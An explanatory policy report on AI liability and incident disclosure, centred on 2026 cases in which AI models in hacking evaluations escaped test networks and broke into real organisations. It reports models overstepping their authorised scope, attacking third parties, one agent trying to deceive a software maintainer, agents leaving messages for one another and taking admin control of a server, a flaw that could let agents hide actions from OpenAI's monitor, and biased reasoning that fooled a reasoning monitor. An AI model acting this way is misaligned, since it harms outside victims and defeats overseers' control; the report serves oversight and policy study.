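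The law also helps with two of employers' problems with hiring software. Developers must notify deployers of important updates within a reasonable time, and both must keep records for at least three years. The developer's records must identify the versions of its system. An employer could then establish that version 4 rejected an applicant, but might still be unable to run that version again.

Many model developers will fall outside the Colorado law. It exempts a company whose component ends up in a decision tool without the company's actual knowledge. It also exempts an earlier developer if an unaffiliated company modifies its product for a different use. The law doesn't cover general chatbots as long as their terms of use forbid using them for these decisions and nobody markets or configures them for that purpose.

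| Party | California and New York | Colorado |
|---|---|---|
| Large frontier developer | Covered | Usually outside, unless it offers its model for such decisions |
| Smaller developer | Outside the duties for large developers | Covered if it offers a tool for such decisions |
| Modifier | Covered only if it is itself a frontier developer | Covered if it turns a product into a decision tool |
| Deployer | Outside | Covered |

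A small company that removes the safeguards from an open model and sells the result as a general chatbot could escape the main duties in all three states. It would also fall far below the EU's compute threshold.

Colorado's enforcement may also be limited. Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties, and the legislature budgeted $46,190 for enforcement in the first year, assuming the work would take 0.4 of a full-time employee. Existing discrimination law still applies, and in discrimination cases a court must divide fault between developer and deployer according to how much each contributed.

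### Control or closeness to the use

California and New York put their duties on the party with the most control over the model, while Colorado puts most of its duties on the party closest to the decision. Each approach has a serious argument in its favor.

The argument for assigning duties by control is that people should answer for what they can change. A developer can correct a fault for all its customers at once, and it may know of failures that no customer has seen. Reed and colleagues object that rules aimed only at users make users liable for risks they can neither understand nor control, and they want regulation to extend along the supply chain. Microsoft, a major supplier of AI services, funded their project. Their main conclusion would give companies like Microsoft more duties, so it doesn't seem to favour the funder. Their suggestion that major suppliers might analyse system-wide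 risks in place of the regulator would suit those companies better.

The argument for placing duties on the deployer, as the party closest to the system's use, is that it knows what the system is for and whom it affects, and chose to use it. Reed and colleagues describe how the Dutch tax authority's automated scoring marked thousands of benefit applicants from minorities as suspected fraudsters. The tax authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate and blamed a poorly understood AI model. The Dutch data protection authority rejected this defence. If it had succeeded, an organisation could have avoided responsibility by using a system it did not understand.

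But duties on deployers can discourage them from looking for faults. Reed and colleagues point out that careful monitoring produces evidence against the company that does it, whereas a company that monitors little can plead ignorance. A bank that compared its refusals across types of worker might find grounds under Article 26 to suspend a profitable system. The same findings could expose it to liability under data protection and financial rules. The bank must still monitor the system, but it has an incentive to do so superficially.

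AI agents make it harder to choose between the two approaches, because neither the developer nor the deployer can fully predict what an agent will do. The deployer can still limit which accounts the agent may open and how much it may spend. Reed and colleagues argue that such technical limits are necessary because reviewing decisions afterwards is not enough.

The developer controls the model's training, the modifier controls its own changes, and the deployer controls what the system may do in its business. It makes sense for each to be responsible for the part it can change, which is broadly how the AI Act works for high-risk systems. This division doesn't cover faults that arise only when the parts work together. The deployer is the best candidate to guard against those first, because it runs the whole system, but it needs information from the developer and modifier.

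British financial regulation requires banks and other firms that outsource important services to make sure that the supplier discloses developments that could affect the service and cooperates with the regulator. The supplier must also give the firm, its auditors and the regulator access to data and premises. Reed and colleagues report that suppliers responded by offering special contract terms to financial customers. A single bank might have little hope of getting such terms from a large technology company, but the rules give any supplier that wants to serve regulated banks a reason to offer them. Reed and colleagues expect more resistance over AI agents, because it is harder to make promises about how agents will behave.

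Britain can also regulate some suppliers directly. The Treasury may designate a company as a critical third party if a failure of its services could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The company must then assess itself every year, test how it would cope with disruption and submit to an annual review. Reed and colleagues think the major model developers will become candidates for designation as banks come to depend on them. But the regime is meant to prevent system-wide disruption, so it would probably not cover a model that wrongly refused loans to seasonal workers as long as the service kept running.

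## Who checks the outside companies that test AI models?

Like banks, AI developers depend on outside suppliers, including companies that test their models. One common test, called capture the flag, measures how well a model can hack. The tester builds a practice network, hides a piece of information in it and tells the model to break in and find it. For this test, developers usually switch off the filters that block hacking in released products, to see what the model can do without them. Everyone outside the practice network then depends on the tester to keep it sealed.

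In 2026 it emerged that Irregular, an Israeli start-up that tests models for several leading developers, had left some of its practice networks connected to the internet. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google had used the connection to break into real organisations.

### Four developers and one testing firm

Anthropic was the first to notice the incidents, after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its own models had escaped from an internal test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Anthropic then began to review its transcripts, which record what a model wrote and did during a test. Anthropic started on 23 July and had identified three incidents by the next day. They involved six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed, three Claude models and three outside organisations.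 In the most serious incident, a model accessed several hundred rows of data in a real company's database.

OpenAI (2026) announced on 4 August that one of its models had broken into a real website during a test run by the company Irregular. Meta made a similar statement a day later, blaming a misconfiguration by Irregular (Pardesi and Dey, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*). Google said nothing publicly until The Wall Street Journal reported the story. On 18 September, Google confirmed that Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May (NDTV Profit, *Google Joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta In Disclosing AI Hacks*).

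| Developer | When it knew | When it went public | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first three incidents | 24 July, from its own review | 30 July | 6 days |
| OpenAI | 29 July, from Irregular | 4 August | 6 days |
| Meta | Late July, according to Irregular | 5 August | About a week |
| Google | Late July, from Irregular | 18 September | About seven weeks |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | August, from its own review | 9 September | Not known exactly |

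Irregular says it informed the developers in late July, according to NDTV Profit, but Anthropic says it was the one that notified Irregular, on 27 July. Both accounts could be true if Irregular was referring to the other three developers, since OpenAI heard from Irregular two days after Anthropic's message. *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular's mid-August account, says the firm took steps to contain the problem after working on it with one of its customers.

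The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) gives a different sequence, in which Irregular alerted Google after learning about the Hugging Face breach. The article also mistakenly connects Irregular with that breach, which occurred during a test OpenAI was running internally. OpenAI describes the Irregular incident as separate.

It is also unclear how many incidents there were. Irregular traces the public disclosures to a single test scenario, in which an invented company's name matched a real web address, and argues that they are not materially separate incidents. But Anthropic reports that each of its first three incidents arose in a different scenario. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* that incidents can share a root cause and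 still be separate. He seems to be right, because although an open connection explains how the models got out, each organisation they entered had its own damage to find and repair.

### Who was supposed to keep the network closed?

Irregular built the practice networks and controlled their settings. Its chief executive, Dan Lahav, told a conference in November that the isolation controls had not been set up as intended. Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’* reports that he blamed human error and time pressure. Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to complete thousands of simulations. But Anthropic attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding between the two companies, and Irregular says it needs a clearer process for agreeing each test's set-up with the customer.

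The developers assumed that the network was closed. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models were both told that they had no internet access. This false statement probably made matters worse, because a model told it cannot reach the internet has a reason to treat whatever it reaches as part of the exercise. Anthropic acknowledges that carefully checking every route to the internet before the tests began would have helped.

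Nobody was watching the tests closely enough to stop the models. Anthropic later admitted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of test transcripts, after the tests had ended, and that third-party tests were the main thing its spring security drive had overlooked. Irregular also had logs, but it argues that they are hard to monitor because models are supposed to hack during the tests, so a standard alarm would go off constantly. The breaches occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, often after hundreds of steps. Justin Elze of the security consultancy TrustedSec told The Record that Irregular should have solved the problem before it offered its testing services.

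The duty to inform the victims was just as vague. Anthropic contacted the three organisations itself and reached two, neither of which had noticed anything. In the other cases, the companies' statements don't make clear who notified the victims. OpenAI says only that the affected parties were notified, while Google and Irregular each say they made sure the victims were told. The victims had no contract with any of these companies, so they depended on one of the companies choosing to contact them.

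Irregular had access to the test environment and authority over its settings, and only it was able to see that the same fault had affected several developers. But its contractual duties were to its customers, and this affected what it said publicly. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 7 August the firm refused to say whether any other clients were affected. Irregular later said it had already told Google by then. It also waited for its customers to make their announcements before publishing its report, out of respect for their processes. Google saw no need for a public announcement because the models had done no damage. Discretion is normal for a supplier, but it meant Google could keep the matter private as long as neither Irregular nor the press disclosed it.

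### What Anthropic found in 481 million transcripts

The first search missed a January breach by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, again in a test that the same partner had built. The search covered only runs in which Anthropic thought Claude could have reached the internet, and it used an AI agent to decide where to look. Staff found the breach in August, about seven months after it happened, when they came across other runs with internet access while collecting transcripts for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

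Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. It first scanned them for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million, about 2 per cent, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

The search found all four known cases again, which gives some reassurance that it could detect incidents of this kind. However, Anthropic was using its own model to look for its own model's misconduct, and it found in separate work that this can fail. A new kind of monitor that its staff tried out, which reads a model's written reasoning, would have missed the most worrying of the incidents because the model's insistence that everything was simulated was persuasive.

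Anthropic's explanation changed more. In July it had said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than a model failure, because the models appeared to believe they were in a simulation. Its September report withdraws part of that explanation. Anthropic now thinks the models were biased in how they read the evidence, favouring interpretations that let them continue, and were reckless about the harm they might do. *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026) still summarises the September report in the July terms.

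To test this, researchers restarted Claude Mythos 5 from various points in its transcript and edited what it saw to make the real internet easier to recognise. The model became more willing to admit that it might cause real harm, but it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. By contrast, Claude Opus 4.7, which had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise, became much less likely to go ahead when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. In a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 scenario, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The models that called this copy a simulation were correct, and Anthropic is cautious about applying these figures to real situations.

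This complicates Constantin's argument that one misconfigured test environment is a problem of managing suppliers, whereas four laboratories losing control of four models would have been a problem of what the models can do. The open network was the supplier's fault, and closing it would have prevented the breaches. But a well-behaved model would have stopped at the first good evidence that its target was real and off limits. Irregular could have closed the network, but it could hardly have done the analysis that revealed the biased reasoning, part of which required looking at the model's internal activity. Anthropic could do that analysis but had no direct view of Irregular's network.

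### When the tester is a government

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar accident in late July, as the Irregular breaches were coming to light. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve hacking exercises on simulated networks. In this case, AISI had deliberately allowed internet access so that the models could download tools, as a human attacker would. It had also switched off the developers' filters. In 10 of the runs, models took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations.

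| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to deceive a volunteer maintainer of public software, who turned it down. AISI found no resulting harm, but admits that several cases came close to causing it and that avoiding it depended on people being alert.

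These rates are far higher than Irregular's one in 10,000, but they are not comparable with it. Every model in AISI's tests had an open connection and a hard task. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the model to think that no permitted solution existed, but models in other runs misbehaved even though they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. OpenAI adds that the instructions named the networks in scope and several out of scope, but did not explain how the models could use the internet.

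The developers replied that the set-up did not represent ordinary use. OpenAI said the tests used reduced safeguards, and Anthropic said Mythos 5 had been running without its usual protections and had deliberately been given internet access. AISI agrees that the public cannot get the models in this form.

This reply answers the fear that any chatbot user might set off such an attack, but it is a poor defence of the testing arrangements. Testers regularly use models with the filters off, so the conditions were typical of testing. They also resemble some uses outside testing. Anthropic gives certain partners access to Mythos 5 without its hacking safeguards and was still developing rules for them at the end of August.

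AISI did fairly well compared with Irregular. Its general security monitoring flagged the behaviour on 28 July, three days after it began, and staff stopped every run within an hour. AISI then published the number of runs, the models involved and its own mistakes, including that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved. But it had no monitor designed to watch the tests as they ran, and it told OpenAI about the problem only on 3 August.

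A public body does not need a developer's fees, so it has one less reason to keep quiet. But no outsider had checked AISI's decision about how risky its tests could be. After the incident, AISI asked METR for an independent review. They had not yet agreed on its scope when AISI published its report.

### Writing down who keeps a test sealed

The quickest remedy is for developers and testers to agree on each party's duties before a test begins. Anthropic has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to commit to a set of practices. Testers must by default run the model in an isolated environment with no internet access, and verify the isolation before every evaluation. They should have the model look for ways out, under close supervision, and should confirm that the exercise can be solved. Each set of instructions must state what the model may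 and may not touch. A monitor must follow the run in real time and, if the model goes out of bounds, alert a person and end the exercise.

One lesson from the Irregular case is that testers should write "you should not access the internet" rather than "you do not have internet access", because the second is a claim that may turn out to be false. A model that finds an open connection can still follow the instruction, but it may take the false claim as a sign that the connection is part of a simulation.

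These practices would probably have prevented the Irregular breaches, because a check before each run should have revealed the open connection. They also clarify that the tester must verify isolation and cannot assume the developer has done so. But they do not make anyone responsible for telling outside victims, and they bind only the organisations that work with Anthropic. OpenAI announced a separate review of its own rules for outside testers, covering internet access, monitoring and when to notify others. A testing firm with four customers could end up with four sets of rules and apply the wrong one under a 48-hour deadline. Irregular has promised a white paper on good practice, which could become the basis for common rules, but the firm would then be helping to write the standard by which others judge it.

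A contract should also cover faults discovered after a test. *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, a commentary in SC Media, points out that such contracts define the engagement but not the equipment used to carry it out. A customer may therefore be unable to find out, three months after a test, whether its runs passed through a faulty configuration. The commentary proposes keeping a record of every evaluation, much as software companies record which version they installed, with what settings and on whose approval. If Irregular had kept such records, it could have given all four customers a list of affected runs when the fault was discovered, and Anthropic might not have needed to search hundreds of millions of transcripts for a breach that dated from January.

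Under all of these arrangements, the developer chooses, pays and supervises the tester. This works reasonably well for containment, because the developer doesn't want its model to attack third parties either. It works less well for test results, because a tester that depends on repeat business has a reason not to report unwelcome findings. The developer can also decide how much of a test to hand over. When OpenAI released its open model gpt-oss, it invited outside assessors to review its internal methods and results rather than repeat the expensive part of the work.

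### Evaluators inside the labs

An embedded evaluator works inside the developer, with access to internal systems and staff. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, each sent one researcher to OpenAI to examine the system that monitors its AI agents. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they found several new weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitor. This was a substantial result for two people in three weeks, and they probably could not have achieved it by sending the model questions from outside.

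OpenAI controlled the terms of the evaluation. The researchers had escorts on site and used OpenAI's devices. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information. The researchers could not disclose what it had removed, though they could in some of their earlier evaluations. OpenAI told them that it had since fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. Some secrecy is reasonable, since attackers can use a published weakness, and developers worry that an evaluator could take trade secrets to a rival. But readers of the summary have to trust OpenAI about what it left out and whether it fixed the weaknesses.

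In October, Anthropic gave METR researchers the same access to internal systems as its employees (Abdullahi, 2026, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*). Anthropic compared the six researchers to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs replied in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that large banks get whole teams of examiners with rotating staff, and that six people cannot audit a laboratory like Anthropic.

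A rough calculation supports him. Six people each reading 100 transcripts a day would need about 60 years to read the 9.2 million that Anthropic flagged in its search. They will have to read a sample or rely on automated review, and the most convenient reviewer is the developer's own model. Bank examiners are also backed by a regulator, whereas METR is there because Anthropic invited it. METR's separate agreement to investigate the four Irregular incidents runs for eight weeks and can continue only if both sides agree, although Anthropic says it intends to give METR all the time it needs.

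As non-profits, METR and Redwood depend less on developers' fees than a commercial tester does. But the developer still chooses them, and nobody outside has a formal duty to supervise their work. METR's role has also become very large. It has worked inside OpenAI and Anthropic, is investigating the Irregular breaches for Anthropic and has discussed reviewing AISI's. It also runs its own tests, and METR (2026) reported that an initial scan had found no evidence of models hacking outsiders during them. It also disclosed that attackers had stolen one of METR's access keys for public models in March and had probed its systems in May, apparently without reaching anything sensitive. METR deserves credit for this openness, but its own reports are the main source on its reliability.

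Embedding would also do little about the original fault, because a researcher embedded at Anthropic can read Anthropic's transcripts but would not automatically see how Irregular configured its network. The January breach did come to light because Anthropic was preparing material for METR, so the prospect of outside review helped before METR had read anything.

### Registered auditors, annual audits and the White House accord

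The remaining proposals come from governments. California's AB 1405 provides for a register of AI auditors, run by a state agency that would also take reports of auditors' misconduct. The audited company would normally still choose and pay the auditor, but the auditor would also answer to the agency. Irregular had no such supervisor. A register would cover a firm like Irregular only if the law treated tests of a model's hacking ability as audits. Audits usually check whether a company follows the rules, not what its model can do.

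Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits, so developers can't choose whether to have one. How much this achieves depends on who appoints the auditor. In financial auditing, the company usually selects and pays its auditor, and it can look for a more lenient one when the contract ends. If AI developers do the same, the annual audit could become a formality. A California-style register would help against auditors who break the rules, but not much against those who are only lenient. A state could avoid the problem by assigning auditors itself and charging developers a fee, though it would need enough qualified auditors.

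At the federal level, Donald Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The signatories include all four developers whose models broke out of Irregular's tests. The Associated Press described the accord as an agreement by the companies to police themselves, with internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The companies will therefore presumably choose and pay their own auditors. Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord. It is voluntary and has no legal force, so a company could legally break its promise and dismiss an inconvenient auditor.

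An auditor could still have been useful at Anthropic in March, two months after the January breach and five months before the company discovered it. A competent auditor would have asked how Anthropic knew that its outside testers' networks were closed. Anthropic now concedes that it relied largely on the configuration of the test environment, which Irregular controlled. To check that configuration, the auditor would have needed the right to inspect Irregular as well. Britain's outsourcing rules for banks already require suppliers to give a customer's auditors such access.

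## Who is told when an AI system harms someone outside the company?

The victims of the Irregular breaches had to rely on one of the companies choosing to contact them. Outsiders were in the same position in four other incidents in 2026, two at OpenAI and two at Anthropic, in which a model being tested interfered with a system unrelated to the test.

In each case, the developer took time to find out what its model had done, and then more time to tell the affected party. Better monitoring shortens the first delay, but a legal deadline usually shortens only the second, because the deadline is counted from when the company finds out.

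### Four incidents in 2026

| Incident | Event | Developer finds out | Affected party hears from developer | Public hears | Days to detect | Days to tell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI | 9 from the start | 0 |
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | Late September, from Australia's prime minister | At most 54 | At least 29 |
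| False homicide tip (Anthropic) | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 9 October | 72 | 9 |
| Visa applications (Anthropic) | One in May, 19 in August | Late September | 8 October | 9 October | 4–5 months for the first, 1–2 months for the rest | Roughly 1–2 weeks |

Hugging Face noticed the breach of its servers before OpenAI did. OpenAI's agents had escaped from a hacking test and broken in using leaked credentials and flaws they had discovered. Hugging Face published a notice on 16 July without knowing who the attacker was. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected its own data.

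According to OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI and Hugging Face needed only one exchange of evidence to realise that they were investigating the same attack. On 19 July, an alert about odd activity in OpenAI's systems led its staff to files that the agents had stored on a third company's service. The files contained Hugging Face credentials. When OpenAI passed these on, Hugging Face had already replaced two of them, and its investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account.

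The zero in the last column makes OpenAI look better than it should, because the company had signs of trouble weeks earlier. Around 26 May, an internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another on a shared software server and reaching the internet against the rules. On 27 June, responders traced an alert to a hacking test that was using the same server, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July, OpenAI found that agents had taken administrator control of the server. It rebuilt the server and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again early the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI accepts that some of them could have triggered an earlier response.

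METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis of the breach, but Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. The analysis therefore doesn't cover the warnings in May and June, or the week when Hugging Face was looking for its attacker. The public has mainly OpenAI's own account of both periods.

The Medicare breach took much longer to reach the victim. An OpenAI agent with the task of researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the national health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of official emails and text messages. OpenAI discovered the breach during a review of billions of past runs and had recorded it by 12 August. It emailed Services Australia on 10 September,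 83 days after the breach. (Counting from 18 June, the American date of the breach, to the Australian date of the email gives 84.)

The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, where nobody read it for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear about the incident until 19 September. Australia was mostly responsible for those nine days, since Services Australia had rated the incident low impact and was handling it as an ordinary security problem. Still, the news would probably have reached them sooner if the email had gone to a minister's office.

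Anthropic's two incidents were less serious. In one, Claude Haiku 4.5 was performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages when it submitted an invented sighting to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that the model's instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms. The tip went to spam and never reached investigators. The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" unacceptable. Detection took up most of that time, so requiring notice on the day of discovery would have shortened the 81-day delay by only nine days.

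The visa applications went through a public form on the State Department's website. A department spokesman said all 20 were incomplete, so nobody processed them, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*. Accounts differ on when they arrived. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) dates the batch of 19 to August 2025, which would mean Anthropic missed it for more than a year. MeriTalk (2026), citing The New York Times, puts all 20 between May and August 2026, and the table uses those dates.

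### Why did the companies wait?

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, answered questions about the Medicare breach at an Australian parliamentary hearing on 6 October. His main explanation, as reported in Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, was that the company wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to the people affected. He added that OpenAI had since learned it is better to give notice with partial information.

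The Hugging Face case supports the lesson more than the explanation. In that case, OpenAI made contact while it was still unsure what had happened, and the victim supplied the missing facts. Services Australia likewise had logs that OpenAI could not see. The flaw also stayed open while OpenAI waited. Services Australia took the portal offline on 15 September, the day its staff confirmed the vulnerability and 88 days after the breach. For at least 29 of those days, OpenAI knew a way to run commands on a government server and the server's owner did not. Kwon agreed that the breach might never have been discovered without OpenAI's email.

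There is a case for checking before warning anyone. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about incidents of this kind, and mistaken warnings would waste a lot of people's time. That could justify a delay of a few days, but it is hard to see why it took four weeks, given that Kwon himself called the breach "not super-sophisticated".

KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* also quotes him as saying that staff had thought of the breach as a technical situation and wanted to contact their technical counterparts. This explains why the email went to a security inbox, but it doesn't explain the delay, because OpenAI could send technical notices quickly. In July it told JFrog about a flaw in JFrog's server software a day after finding that OpenAI's agents had exploited it to compromise the server.

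In September, OpenAI also argued that the industry lacks a standard for disclosing unintended behaviour by models. Its agents had by then filled a dormant German wiki for software developers with roughly 17,000 unwanted posts, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI confirmed the episode only after Reuters had reported it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, but that denial does not address the claim about executives.

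That companies had no agreed rule about when to publish such behaviour is a better excuse for not telling the public than for not telling the victim. Telling the owner of a vulnerable system about the vulnerability is an old custom in computer security, and OpenAI followed it with JFrog. According to an Australian official's email of 18 September, which summarised news reports, OpenAI has since set itself targets of publishing within six business days when an incident is ready to disclose and within 12 when it needs a minor investigation. Twelve business days from 12 August would have been 28 August, almost two weeks before OpenAI wrote to Services Australia.

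Anthropic's explanation concerns detection. Its review, as PJ Media quotes it, began with hacking tests, then widened to incidents of similar severity, and only then turned to milder ones, which is a sensible order for a company with hundreds of millions of transcripts. Anthropic also said the newly found cases had minimal real-world impact. That seems right, but the company could not have been sure of it when it found the tip on 28 September, because it could see the form Claude had submitted but only the police could know whether a detective was working on it.

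More recent events suggest that faster notice is possible. Kwon said OpenAI now monitors models in real time during training and testing, and that it had alerted the government of New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours. But a single case, in the week before a parliamentary hearing, is limited evidence of OpenAI's usual practice. OpenAI's new incident plan also leaves it considerable discretion, since it provides for telling affected parties "where appropriate". In a follow-up letter, US congressman Casar has asked Anthropic for its internal rules on when it must inform victims and the government.

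The affected party may not want the incident made public. Services Australia's security chief wrote that he would seek OpenAI's agreement not to publish anything about the breach without mutual consent. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that Anthropic withheld the names of outside organisations in its October report, in some cases at their request. A company can respect such wishes and still tell the victim at once.

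### What the reporting laws require

Data-breach laws generally require the organisation that held the data to report a breach, since intruders are not expected to report themselves. When a developer's model breaks into another organisation's systems, however, the developer is a known company that may learn of the breach months before the victim does. Newer laws do place duties on developers, but they were written for other kinds of events.

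| Rule | What triggers a report | Who receives it | Deadline after the company becomes aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | A critical safety incident | State Office of Emergency Services | 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A safety incident, or a reasonable belief that one has occurred | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
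| EU AI Act, Article 55 | A serious incident involving a model with systemic risk | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay |
| Code of practice under the AI Act | Serious incidents, including serious cybersecurity breaches | Same as Article 55 | 2 to 15 days depending on the harm, 5 for a cybersecurity breach |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, since 11 September 2026 | An actively exploited flaw in a product, or a severe incident affecting its security | The EU's Single Reporting Platform | 24 hours for a warning, 72 hours for a fuller notice |

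California's threshold is high. Critical safety incidents include a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. New York's law is similar but, according to Mondaq, is stricter about timing and also covers incidents that a developer merely has reason to suspect.

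Both state laws cover internal models, so an accident during testing can qualify. California's definition doesn't depend on where the victims are. But the report goes to a state office, which may pass it to other state bodies and the federal government. The law has no similar provision for sharing it with foreign governments or the victim.

The EU's AI Act counts an incident as serious if it leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. The voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed, adds serious cybersecurity breaches, so its definition comes closer to covering the incidents of 2026. The rules are weakest on testing, because the Act excludes research, testing and development on a model before it reaches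 the market. An accident with a model that never leaves the laboratory is therefore probably outside Article 55 of the Act, though a test version of a model already on sale is harder to exclude. Neither Article 55 nor the code requires the developer to tell the victim in either case.

The Cyber Resilience Act has the shortest deadlines, which Mondaq summarises. It also requires manufacturers to inform affected users, meaning users of the faulty product. If the Hugging Face breach had happened after 11 September, the Act might have required JFrog, whose software had the flaws, to report them, but JFrog would have depended on OpenAI to tell it about them. The duty may not have applied at all, because the Act defines an actively exploited flaw as one that a malicious actor has used, and it is unclear whether an AI agent trying to pass a test counts as malicious.

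### Would any of these rules have warned Australia sooner?

OpenAI had found the Medicare breach by 12 August. Each deadline in the table runs from that date, as if the rule had been in force and covered the breach.

| Rule | Report due by | Would it have applied? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | 27 August | Almost certainly not. There were no injuries and little damage |
| RAISE Act | 15 August | No. It was not yet in force, and the harm was far too small |
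| AI Act and code of practice | 17 August, as a cybersecurity breach | Doubtful. The breach may not have been serious enough, and the model was an internal one |
| Cyber Resilience Act | 13 August | No. The flaw was in Australia's portal, not an OpenAI product, and the duty began a day after the email |

All of these dates are at least two weeks before the email, so the deadlines are short enough. But the breach was too small, or of the wrong kind, for the rules to apply. Even if they had all applied, the reports would have gone to offices in California, New York and the EU, and someone there would have had to think to forward them to Canberra. The rules also wouldn't have shortened the roughly 54 days OpenAI took to notice the breach.

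It would make sense to set a high threshold for reports to a regulator and a much lower one for notice to the victim. Regulators have a fair objection to lowering their own threshold, since OpenAI alone has notified more than 100 organisations and a state emergency office has little use for a report about a false tip in a spam folder. A victim, however, would receive only notices about its own systems, which often only it can repair. For victims, a threshold such as "the model entered or altered a system without permission, or submitted false information to it" would cover all four incidents.

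Someone would still have to decide who the victim is. In the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's agents also used an account belonging to a customer of an unnamed company, and ran commands inside a customer's application on Modal, a cloud platform that was itself unharmed. If a rule required notice only to the platform, the customer would depend on the platform to pass it on.

### New demands from Washington and Canberra

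The US government has asked for something closer to this lower threshold. On 4 October, Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force, headed by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, to coordinate AI policy. Five days later, after Anthropic disclosed its incidents, the Force said that AI companies must promptly disclose incidents involving their models, cooperate with those affected, repair the harm and prevent a repetition. It called this process "not optional" and a critical national security responsibility. According to the Polish broadcaster RMF24, it also warned that it would not tolerate late reports.

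Of the American and European demands, only this one would have meant telling Services Australia directly about the Medicare breach in August, provided that it extends to victims abroad. But the statement set no penalty for a company that stays silent and no deadline in days. It also came from a body that was five days old and had a mandate to make recommendations.

Clayton's later remarks make it harder to read the statement as a binding rule. On 17 October he said that the Force was considering mandatory reporting requirements, which would be unnecessary if reporting were already mandatory. He also said of AI products that hack into websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible." The Force's recommendations are due at the beginning of February 2027, 120 days after its creation. Until then, a company that ignores the statement risks angering the administration, which may matter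 much more to companies that want government contracts.

Australia is considering a reporting law for AI-related security incidents, and the government may introduce AI safety legislation in 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic told the October hearing that they would welcome mandatory reporting. Their support is credible because a clear rule would spare them arguments about what they should have disclosed, and they already promise to give notice within days. An Australian law could name a recipient in Canberra and require notice to the affected agency, which would correct the two failings that the Medicare case exposed in the American and European rules. The law would also have to bind a company whose staff, servers and transcripts may all be in the United States.

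## How far does a government's authority over a foreign-built model reach?

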